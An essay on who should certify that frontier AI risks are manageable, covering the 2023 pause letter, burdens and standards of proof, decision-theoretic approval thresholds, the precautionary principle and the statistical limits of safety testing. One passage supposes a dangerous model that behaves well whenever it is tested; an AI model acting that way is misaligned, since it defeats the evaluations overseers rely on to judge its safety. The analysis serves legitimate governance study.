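# Who certifies that an AI system's risks are manageable, and by what standard of proof

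## What the demand for confidence asks, and the terms it depends on

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute asked the companies that build the most capable AI systems to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter also contains a more general rule that companies should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident" that the systems will do good and that "their risks will be manageable". The institute added that there must be good reasons for this confidence, and that the more a system could affect the world, the more confident people should be before building it.

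The pause did not happen, although the institute has since counted 31,810 signatures. By September 2023 it was calling for regulation, in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). Axios reported in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, now thought British-led talks were the best chance of slowing AI down. Any scheme for approving AI systems still needs some version of the rule about confidence, and whether a company may go ahead depends on the details that the institute left out.

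The rule concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 but is now far behind it. The rule also depends on a certifier, meaning any person or body whose judgment that a system is safe enough allows its development or release to go ahead. In the letter, the certifier is "we".

### Who "we" are, and how sure

Read literally, "we" means the people who signed, but nobody seems to have intended 30,000 people to vote on each new model. The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that its staff wrote the text after consulting a few AI researchers and heads of NGOs, and that the other signatories first saw it when they were asked to sign.

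The institute's letter does rule out one candidate, saying that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Akhil (2023) gave a reason in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, arguing that no single company can forecast what extremely powerful AI would mean for society. The letter suggests instead that AI labs and independent experts write shared safety protocols, which "independent outside experts" would audit and oversee. The labs would therefore help write the rules by which outsiders judged them. The institute did not explain who would appoint the outsiders, who would pay them, or what would happen if they disagreed. These omissions matter because of the risk of capture, in which a certifier's judgment bends towards the interests of those it judges.

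The letter gives two standards for how sure the certifier must be. The first is "confident". The second, two paragraphs later, is that the protocols are to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of a criminal trial. In a footnote, the institute claimed ample legal precedent for this and cited the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That is a much weaker test. Most people regard the risk of driving as reasonable, though nobody believes beyond a reasonable doubt that driving is safe. The criminal standard also fits poorly with the demand that confidence grow with the stakes, because a rule that starts at the highest level of confidence cannot require more for a more dangerous system. Decision theory can provide a formula for how much confidence should rise with potential harm,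 but the letter doesn't include one.

The institute's policy brief *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), published three weeks later, was more concrete about evidence. It proposed that accredited outside auditors test general-purpose models for, among other things, their potential as weapons and their tendency to behave unethically. The auditors would certify a model only if its developer could show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks. The developer would also have to disclose any residual risk (risk that remains after safeguards are in place) that was "deemed tolerable". The brief did not specify who would decide what was tolerable, but it clearly made the developer responsible for proving the case.

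### How the waiting ends

The institute never settled what would end the pause. In the FAQ, it set a length of six months but no condition for ending it. When asked what it expected to happen in that time, it said that the coordination it wanted "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and that a pause could help build the political will. Less than a month later, in the April brief, it described the same pause as lasting until labs had protocols that ensured safety beyond a reasonable doubt.

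The FAQ offers a precedent. In the 1970s biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA because of possible hazards, and in 1975 leading scientists and government experts met at Asilomar to prohibit some experiments and write rules for the others. That halt ended because identifiable people reached an agreement. The FAQ names no meeting, body or vote that would have ended a halt on AI.

The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike a six-month pause, which ends unless someone renews it, this prohibition would stay in place until someone lifted it. It is a form of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has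 proved harm.

The Statement is clearer than the letter about who must be persuaded, but hardly clearer about how sure they must be. Consensus measures how many people agree, not how confident each of them is. If nearly every expert thought a project would probably go well, there would be broad consensus behind a weak belief, and the text does not rule out counting it. Nor does it specify whether a poll, an election or an act of parliament would establish public buy-in. Definitions of the superintelligence to be prohibited also vary. The Statement's own page says it would significantly outperform all humans "on essentially all cognitive tasks", whereas Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, says "most" such tasks. A system could meet the looser definition well before the stricter one. Hardin also quotes a signatory, the computer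 scientist Stuart Russell, who describes a standard much easier to meet than consensus. He says the Statement is not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require "adequate safety measures".

Critics objected to the exit condition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, collected the argument in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The policy writer Dean Ball said there that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. The phrase "until proven safe" worried him because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour". One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology in history had met both conditions.

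Tegmark's reply works against the complaint that the Statement is vague. It works less well against Ball's complaint, because a ban on child labour has no clause for lifting it, so nobody has to say what evidence would lift it. A prohibition that is supposed to end does have to specify that evidence. Otherwise the likely result is perpetual deferral, in which approval is never refused but no attainable evidence would secure it. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other dangers. That is sensible, but the Statement he signed sets a different condition.

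### Burden of proof

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from courts, which have had to decide under uncertainty for centuries. The burden of proof determines which side must produce evidence and which side loses if the evidence falls short. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished these two parts as the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* illustrates the rule with a trial in which nobody introduces any evidence, so the side with the burden loses.

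The Schaffer case itself shows how much can hang on this. A school district in Maryland had drawn up a plan for teaching Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities. His parents thought the plan inadequate, sent him to a private school and asked the district to pay. After a three-day hearing an administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents had the burden, and ruled for the district. A federal court then decided that the burden was the district's. The same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The plan that had passed now failed, and all that had moved was the burden. (An appeals court later put the burden back on the parents, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision.)

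The Court remarked that very few cases end with the evidence evenly balanced. That is probably right for school disputes. With a new AI model, nobody has seen the harm in question happen and the tests are new, so the evidence may usually fail to settle the matter. The outcome would then depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof.

The burden of proof usually falls on whoever wants to change the present state of affairs, as the Court explained. With AI, it can be unclear who that is. A company that wants to train a more powerful model is changing the world, but if the law already lets it do so, the official who wants to stop it is the one asking for a change. Another consideration is who has the facts. The Schaffers argued that nobody should have to prove what only the other side knows, and the Court called this their most plausible argument. It rejected the argument because Congress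 had given parents the right to see the school's records and to get an independent evaluation, in some cases at public expense. An outsider who must prove that an AI model is dangerous, but cannot examine the model or the developer's test results, has no such remedy.

### Standard of proof

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden of proof to win. In Addington v. Texas (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court described it as an instruction to the person deciding the facts about the "degree of confidence our society thinks he should have". The open letter uses a similar word. American law has three main standards of proof.

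| Standard | Typical use in US courts | What a developer with the burden would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Disputes over money between private parties | The system is more likely than not safe enough |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Fraud, deportation, loss of citizenship | The case for safety is well ahead of the case against |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions | No reasonable doubt about safety remains |

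Each standard of proof divides the risk of a wrong decision differently. Under preponderance, the Court noted, the two sides share that risk about equally, which is fair when a mistaken payment hurts one side as much as a missed payment hurts the other. The same standard would allow approval of an AI system with a 49 per cent chance of being unsafe. In a criminal trial, society takes almost all the risk and accepts that some guilty people go free.

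Frank Addington's case bears on AI more directly than most because it depended on a prediction. His mother had petitioned to have him committed to a mental hospital indefinitely. He conceded that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was dangerous. The Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was too weak a standard when one side could lose his liberty. But it declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which works in criminal trials because they concern "specific, knowable facts", such as whether the accused did the act. Psychiatric judgment is less certain, and the Court saw "a serious question" whether a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was ill and likely to be dangerous. It chose a standard between the two, clear and convincing evidence.

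A claim that an AI system will not cause a disaster is also a prediction based on experts' readings of incomplete evidence, so the criminal standard of proof may be out of reach for it too. In the Texas case, an impossible standard would have left the man free, because the state had to prove he was dangerous before confining him. Under the open letter, it would stop the system from being built, because developers have to prove safety first. People who expect catastrophe may count that in the standard's favour. The Court also gave weight to the fact that doctors and relatives would keep watching a patient and could get a mistaken commitment corrected. The worst mistakes about AI might not be correctable, though some others would be.

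The idea also appears outside the courts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 170.3 Definitions*, which governs food additives in the United States, defines a substance as safe when there is "reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that its intended use is harmless. The drafters added that complete certainty is impossible. Their definition specifies who must be sure, how sure, and of what, while the open letter and the Statement do not specify all three. The burden is to show safety, so a product can be blocked without proof of harm. The FDA's *Import Alert 45-06* (2026) has inspectors detain stevia leaf intended for ordinary food because the toxicological information on it is inadequate. The agency has not found the leaf harmful, but it has not received enough evidence that the leaf is harmless, and the outcome is the same for a product that needs approval.

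### Training, internal use and release

The word "developed" in the letter covers at least three decisions a certifier might have to make: whether a company may train a model, whether it may use the model internally, and whether it may release the model to others.

The letter was about training. In it, the institute agreed with an earlier remark by OpenAI that independent review might be needed "before starting to train future systems", and the FAQ exempted systems already on the market. The April brief proposed separate requirements for training and release. Governments would give a company access to large amounts of computing power only after it had completed a comprehensive risk assessment, and auditors would have to certify the finished model before deployment, based on what the developer demonstrated to them. The assessment required for training must include a detailed plan for minimising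 risk, but the brief sets no level of risk at which access would be refused.

Neither the letter nor the FAQ mentions internal use. But a company can use a new model for its own software and research long before any customer sees it, and give it access to systems that outsiders never touch. During that time, a thief could copy the model, or the model could do damage through the company's network. A certifier who looked only at releases would learn of either event afterwards.

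The available evidence also differs at each point. Before training there is no model to test, so a certifier has only the developer's plans, the amount of computing involved and the behaviour of earlier models. The Statement's condition, consensus that development "will be done safely", applies at this point, when the least evidence is available. That is why Ball's objection has force: some of the evidence scientists would want may come only from building something close to what is prohibited. Before internal use the model exists, though perhaps only its developer can examine it. By release there can be test results and a record of use inside the company.

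Release is also the decision governments have found easiest to regulate. Aguirre told Axios that China's approval process for products such as chatbots proved that a state could slow releases. But a release can be the hardest decision to reverse. Akhil reported that Meta's language model LLaMA leaked onto a public file-sharing network within days of its release in 2023. After that, no certifier could have recalled the copies.

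## Theory: how sure a certifier should be before saying yes

The open letter called for confidence that grows with the stakes but didn't explain how to calculate the confidence required. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, offers a rule that needs only three quantities: the probability p that a system is safe, the benefit B that people lose if a certifier refuses a safe system, and the net loss L if the certifier approves a dangerous one.

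Refusal leaves things as they are, so it counts as zero. Approval brings B with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth pB − (1 − p)L. The certifier should approve when that is above zero, which means when

pB > (1 − p)L

Adding pL to both sides gives p(L + B) > L, and dividing by L + B gives the threshold:

p > L/(L + B)

Only the ratio of L to B matters.

| Loss from approving a dangerous system | p must be above | Largest acceptable chance of danger |
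|---|---|---|
| Equal to B | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 9 times B | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| 99 times B | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| 9,999 times B | 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99,999 times B | 0.99999 | 1 in 100,000 |

The first row is the preponderance-of-the-evidence standard, and the lower rows show how quickly it becomes too weak as L rises above B.

John Kaplan, an American law professor, derived the same rule for juries in 1968. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* explains that he compared the harm of acquitting a guilty person, Dg, with the harm of convicting an innocent one, Di. A jury should convict when the probability of guilt is above 1/(1 + Dg/Di). Acquitting the guilty corresponds to refusing a safe system, and convicting the innocent to approving a dangerous one, so replacing Dg with B and Di with L gives L/(L + B).

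Kaplan also asked why judges don't simply give jurors a number, such as 0.995. Part of his answer was that in any rational system the number would change with the crime, and even with the defendant. This is almost the same as the letter's rule, in which the threshold rises towards 1, without ever reaching it, as L grows and B stays fixed.

The letter's rule, which tied confidence to the size of a system's "potential effects", needs one correction. Confidence has to rise only when the potential harm grows faster than the potential benefit. If both are ten times larger, the threshold stays the same. Harm plausibly does grow faster for the most powerful systems, since a catastrophe could destroy everything people already have, including the benefits of every earlier system. But a certifier who relies on this still needs somebody to defend the claim that L grows faster than B.

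Because L is a *net* loss, a company that expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model next month can argue that its own release adds little harm. By the same reasoning, the release also adds little benefit. A certifier with authority over both companies can't accept this argument, because it can refuse to certify either model.

Small risks add up over repeated approvals. If a certifier approves 100 systems, each with a 99 per cent chance of being safe, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 63 per cent. If each failure does limited damage, the benefits of the safe systems may make up for it. But if a single failure would do permanent, worldwide damage, the certifier needs a limit on the total risk as well as on the risk from each system.

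### When to wait for more evidence

A certifier can often answer "not yet". The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which deals with irreversible decisions about nature. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model with a piece of land and two periods. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. If the owner preserves it instead, they can still choose to develop or preserve it in the second period, when they know more about what each choice is worth.

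An owner who waits can choose after learning the facts. Leaving aside any loss from the delay, this is on average never worse than choosing once based on the average of the possible futures, as cost-benefit analysts, including Fisher by his own admission, had usually done. Economists call the difference quasi-option value, the value of keeping the option open.

Suppose a system would bring a benefit of 100 if safe and a loss of 900 if dangerous, so the threshold for approval is 0.9. The certifier puts p, the probability that the system is safe, at 0.92. Approving now is worth 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 900 = 20, so under the simple rule the certifier should approve it. Now suppose the certifier could first order a six-month study that always passes a safe system, but the delay would reduce the benefit from 100 to 90.

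| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Approve now | 20 |
| Wait for a study that catches every dangerous system | 82.8 |
| Wait for a study that catches half of them | 46.8 |
| Wait for a study that catches one in ten | 18 |
| Wait and learn nothing, then approve | 10.8 |

A decisive study is worth four times as much as approving at once, even though the system has already passed the threshold. But a study here must catch about 13 per cent of dangerous systems to justify the delay, so one that catches only one in ten isn't worth doing.

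The algebra is simple too. Call the cost of delay c. If a decisive study is coming, approving now beats waiting only when pB − (1 − p)L is more than p(B − c), which reduces to

p > L/(L + c)

This is the original threshold with the cost of delay in place of the whole benefit. A certifier who waits for a decisive study gives up only the benefit lost to the delay, so it should require much more confidence to approve before the study is done. In the example, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.989. If the study catches only a fraction d of dangerous systems, the condition becomes p > dL/(dL + c). This threshold falls towards zero as d does, leaving only the original threshold to meet.

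All this assumes that approval is permanent. If the certifier can withdraw it before much damage occurs, L is smaller and the certifier can learn from early use. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall the copies of a model that has leaked, as LLaMA did.

Waiting can be a mistake for two reasons. First, the evidence may never come. OECD's *Quasi-option value* says that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, thinks waiting can't resolve much of the uncertainty that matters about AI, because people find out how new applications behave only by using them, and some harm is inevitable along the way. Second, delay can itself cause harm. The OECD's example is climate change, where waiting avoids spending money that nobody can recover but also allows warming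 that nobody can reverse. An AI system that could strengthen hospitals' computer defences would pose the same problem, since attacks would continue while the certifier waited.

Neither of these is a reason to approve. A certifier who can learn nothing more should stop waiting and apply the original threshold, which may well mean refusing. A developer can respond to a refusal by changing the system or abandoning it, but endless deferral gives it nothing to respond to.

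It is uncertain how much the value of waiting matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but its effect was much smaller than that of ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. If AI is similar, arguments about the length of a pause matter less than arguments about L and B.

### Precaution, weak and strong

The precautionary principle is an older answer to the same problem, and its versions differ a great deal. Governments adopted a weak version in 1992 as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. In terms of the formula, a regulator may act even when a system is probably safe, but the principle does not oblige a developer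 to prove anything.

Six years later, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and went further. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they agreed that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect. They also agreed that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to carry out an activity, not on the public. This is a strong version of the precautionary principle, although they did not specify how much proof would be enough. They wanted decisions to be made through an open and democratic process that examined every alternative, including doing nothing.

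The best-known critic of the strong version is the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepted the weak version as a truism, though a useful one, because companies and politicians do sometimes demand certainty of harm before they will act. He objected that the strong version "leads in no direction at all". If a possible risk is enough to forbid an action, it also forbids the alternatives, because they carry risks too. Banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Testing drugs for longer protects some patients from bad drugs but deprives others of good ones. A stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water might have led some households to switch to private wells that contained more of it. Sunstein concluded that people find the principle workable only because they look at some of the risks and ignore the rest.

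A regulator who follows the principle as Sunstein defined it makes the mistake of counting L in the formula but leaving out B. Including the deaths that a refused system would have prevented in B lowers the threshold, to 0.5 if refusal could be as disastrous as approval. Whether B is ever that large for a frontier AI system is a question of fact, and supporters of faster development think it is.

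Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replied that Sunstein had criticized an extreme version of the principle. Sunstein's definition required regulation of any possible risk, even on speculative evidence and at high cost, while the Wingspread group had asked for much less. In Sachs's own version, regulators restrict a serious threat by default, and the proponent must present evidence to overcome that default. Legislators decide how strong the evidence must be. They could even choose a cost-benefit test and require the company, instead of the government, to show that the benefits are larger. The default restriction could be a warning or a limit on where and how people use the product, instead of a ban.

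I think Sachs wins this exchange on the burden of proof and Sunstein wins it on guidance.

Shifting the burden of proof doesn't by itself forbid everything, because it can be combined with any standard of proof. But the principle settles very little until somebody chooses that standard. Sunstein himself wrote that "everything depends" on what those with the burden must show.

Sunstein later proposed two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. This applies Arrow and Fisher's reasoning to law. When catastrophe is possible, regulators should take extra care over the worst outcomes. Sunstein applied the earlier warning to both principles, since regulation can also cause irreversible harm, and removing one worst case sometimes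 creates more serious problems. Most writers also require the threat to be realistic, and according to Hopster, everyone working on the precautionary principle seems to agree.

### Why the threshold is partly a value judgment

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments as part of their scientific work. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

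Engineers may be able to estimate p, the chance of catastrophe, but no experiment can determine how many cured diseases would make up for that chance, or whose losses should count. Two certifiers with the same test results and p can therefore reach opposite decisions without either making a technical mistake.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do with them. For AI, testers would supply p and an elected government would choose the threshold. This is a good division of labour, but testers would still have to make value judgements. Rudner had pointed out that settling on a probability is itself a decision to accept a claim. Testers must decide how long to look for dangerous behaviour and whether an ambiguous result counts as a failure. A tester who worries mainly about missing a danger will make those choices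 differently from one who worries about false alarms, so they will report different values of p.

### Putting the burden on developers

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators choose categories of risk, set an acceptable level for each, and require developers to show that they are below it. Its illustrative levels are 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control or helping to cause a biological attack, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock or an unprecedented concentration of power. By the formula, a limit of 1 in 100,000 makes sense if the loss would be about 100,000 times the benefit. The proposal doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each model, each company or each year, which would make a large difference with many models on the market.

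One reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that if outside testers have to prove danger, a model passes whenever they run out of time, money or ideas before finding any. The developer also knows how it trained the model and has far more staff to examine it. Sachs adds that companies that carry this burden have a reason to research their products' risks before any harm occurs.

The formula also helps determine who should have to produce evidence. Suppose a certifier would put p at 0.9 before seeing any evidence about a particular system. If the threshold is 0.99, the certifier will refuse unless the developer produces evidence in the system's favor. If the threshold is 0.8, the certifier will approve unless objectors produce evidence against it. Developers should therefore bear the burden of proof when the stakes are high enough to put the threshold above the certifier's initial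 estimate, and there is no need to impose that burden for every chatbot.

Opponents object that a literal demand for proof would amount to a ban, since nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe. They also expect a weaker demand to fail, because companies might produce huge safety files that only the largest could afford, or prove something narrow that has little to do with the danger. Supporters usually answer that they mean evidence, and that no regulator needs a mathematical proof.

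Whether that answer works depends on how much evidence the certifier needs. A certifier that gives a system a 0.9 probability of being safe puts the odds of safety at 9 to 1. To reach 0.99, or 99 to 1, it needs evidence that is 11 times as likely to appear if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. To reach 0.99999, it needs evidence about 11,000 times as likely. Suppose every safe system passes a test and one in ten dangerous systems does too. Two such tests would be enough to reach 0.99, and five would be enough to reach 0.99999, if their errors were independent.

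The tests may not be independent. A dangerous model might pass all of them for the same reason, for instance because it behaves well whenever it is tested. If a dangerous model has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing that, no number of passes can raise the odds that the model is safe by more than a factor of 1,000, and p can't rise above about 0.9999. A limit of 1 in 100 would then be demanding but attainable, while a limit of 1 in 100,000 would in effect be a ban until someone developed a different kind of evidence.

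*Affirmative safety* lists some candidates, including evidence about a model's internal workings and about how its developer trained it, but concedes that, as of 2024, research on models' internal mechanisms had produced nothing that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. A regulator who sets a limit that current methods cannot show has been met should say so openly and name the research that would change that.

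### When experts disagree about p

So far p has been a single number, but experts' estimates of it for frontier AI differ widely, and small differences matter most when the threshold is high. With a threshold of 0.99, nine of ten equally credible experts might put p at 0.999 and the tenth at 0.9. Nine would approve the system, but the certifier's decision depends on how it combines the ten estimates.

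| How the certifier combines the estimates | Resulting p | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the average | 0.9891 | Refuse |
| Takes the middle estimate | 0.999 | Approve |
| Takes the geometric average of the odds | 0.9984 | Approve |
| Uses the lowest credible estimate | 0.9 | Refuse |

None of these methods is obviously wrong. The simple average lets one worried expert strongly influence the result, which is appropriate if that expert has noticed something the others missed, but not if the expert is just pessimistic by temperament. All four methods would lead to approval at a threshold of 0.5, but a certifier for high-stakes systems should choose its method before it sees the estimates. Otherwise, it could pick whichever method gives the answer it wants.

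The estimates are so far apart partly because of how people construct them. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, suggests breaking the risk of extinction into parts: whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people, whether its goals will conflict with human goals, and whether it would then wipe people out. He argues that history offers some guidance on each part, and multiplying their probabilities gives an estimate. But multiplying also magnifies disagreement. If one person gives each part a 50 per cent chance and another gives each 10 per cent, their estimates are 12.5 per cent and 0.1 per cent, a 125-fold difference.

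Tokson was replying to the computer scientists behind *AI Snake Oil*, who thought such estimates too weak a basis for restricting anyone's freedom. He answered that governments have long regulated risks they couldn't measure precisely, such as pandemics. When the probabilities are this uncertain and catastrophe is a serious possibility, he favours maximin, the rule of ignoring p and choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

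Maximin can mean giving up large benefits. The philosopher John Rawls, who made it famous, thought it suited situations in which people can't estimate the probabilities, can't accept the worst outcome, and care little about what they would gain by taking the risk. The first two conditions may well hold for frontier AI. The third is doubtful, since the possible gains include cures for diseases that kill people now. Anyone who applies maximin anyway is assuming, without argument, that B is close to zero.

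A certifier can be cautious in a less drastic way. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends versions of precaution that give more weight to the worst cases without ignoring the others, and bases them on aversion to risk rather than to unknown probabilities. One simple way to add this to the formula is to multiply L by a weight. If the harm from a catastrophe is 99 times the benefit and the certifier counts that harm double, the threshold rises from 0.99 to about 0.995. The certifier still has to estimate p, and it must also publish the weight it used.

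## Testing: what trials of a model can establish

Much of what a certifier knows about a system's safety comes from evaluations, which inform safety decisions by testing what a model can do or how it behaves. In the simplest kind, testers try the model many times and count the failures. The best possible result is zero failures, and a short calculation shows how strongly that result supports a claim of safety.

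Suppose the model fails in a fraction f of uses, and the trials are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, a tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, which leaves

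f ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a model could still fail as often as once in 1,000 uses, which would be 1,000 failures a day if people used it a million times a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures still possible at a million uses a day |
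|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 every three years or so |

The 95 per cent is the chance that 3,000 trials will expose a model that fails once in 1,000 uses, not the chance that a model which passes is more reliable than that. A model with that failure rate still has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so a developer that keeps repeating the test will eventually get a clean run. A developer that fixes the model after a failure has, strictly speaking, a new model and must start the count again.

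The rule can also fail good systems, since a model whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of producing the required failure-free run. Testers can allow for some failures, but then they need more trials. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the formula n ≥ (z/d)² × f̂, where f̂ is the observed failure rate, d is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If f̂ and d are each half the limit, a limit of one in a million requires about 7.7 million trials instead of 3 million.

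Most test suites for AI are far smaller than that. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark, should raise a certifier's odds that the rate of harm is half a given rate rather than the full rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the clean result multiplies those odds by about 14. At 1 in 1,000 it multiplies them by 1.3, and at 1 in 100,000 it barely changes them. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur still considers benchmarks effective for common harms, and a developer can calculate in advance which claims a given benchmark could support.

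### Aircraft, cars and prior evidence

Engineers ran into this limit long before language models. Aviation standards allow a critical function such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) takes this figure as its model for certifying AI. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, then at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody could establish such rates by testing. They also considered the usual remedy, in which separate teams write versions of a program and a vote among the versions decides the output. This helps only to the extent that the versions fail independently, and testers can't establish independence at such low failure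 rates either.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, published the same year by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, describes the problem in terms of belief. Someone who starts with no information and watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure.

The best-known version concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared them with the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again, with miles as trials. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half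 years to cover that distance.

Prior evidence can narrow the gap. Suppose a certifier has studied how a program works and is 90 per cent sure that it lacks a certain fault. If the fault would cause one failure in 1,000 uses, 3,000 clean trials raise that confidence to 99.4 per cent, because a faulty program would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. If the fault would cause one failure in a million uses, the same trials raise it to only 90.03 per cent, so nearly all the confidence still comes from the study. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a certifier who is extremely confident after a feasible amount of testing must have been nearly as confident at the start, and has to justify that initial confidence on other grounds.

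### A regulator's number

Levy and Perl want regulators to use this kind of arithmetic anyway. In the first stage of their scheme, a public authority sets an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of inputs over which it must hold. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which accepts some deaths in exchange for mobility and which engineers can't settle alone. In the second stage, the developer verifies by sampling that the system meets δ, without access to its internal workings. Jeffrey proposed a similar division of labour.

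The sampling tool, called RoMA, suits classifiers, such as a network that labels images from a car's camera. It makes many slightly altered copies of one image and records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the curve shows how often a wrong answer would cross a set level of confidence. RoMA can therefore estimate a failure rate even if none of the copies causes a failure. A companion tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random set of images, averages the results and adds a margin of error to get an upper bound. The system passes if this bound is no higher than δ.

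Earlier work had checked RoMA against exact calculations on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. RoMA's estimates were within 1 per cent of the true probabilities and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. That is a good result, but the networks had only 300 neurons. Levy and Perl's own case study, of an automatic emergency brake with δ set at one in a billion, sets out the steps but gives no measured failure rate.

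The sample for that brake would be enormous. The margin of error in gRoMA comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from the truth. For 99 per cent confidence and a margin of t, it requires

n = ln(100)/(2t²)

If δ is a rate per image, t can't be larger than one in a billion, and n comes to about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if none of them shows any risk. Counting clean trials directly would take about 4.6 billion trials. The bell curve assumption is also weak. A few thousand scores can show that the middle of the distribution looks normal, but the estimate depends on the far tail, where there are hardly any data.

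General-purpose models break several of the remaining assumptions. A classifier chooses from a list of labels, and a wrong label is easy to recognise, but a language model can produce any text or take any action its tools permit. When testers add typing errors to a language model's prompts, the scores often don't follow a normal curve, so the formal guarantee no longer holds, although in one check the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. RoMA also covers only accidental failures, not deliberate attacks, and a person who wants help with a weapon will search for the one prompt that works. A certificate also doesn't cover inputs outside the agreed range, and people constantly find new uses for these models. Levy and Perl list the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem.

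Their first stage still works despite all this. A regulator can specify δ for any system, and a developer that can't show it has met δ will at least know how far short its evidence falls.

### Drawing out what a model can do

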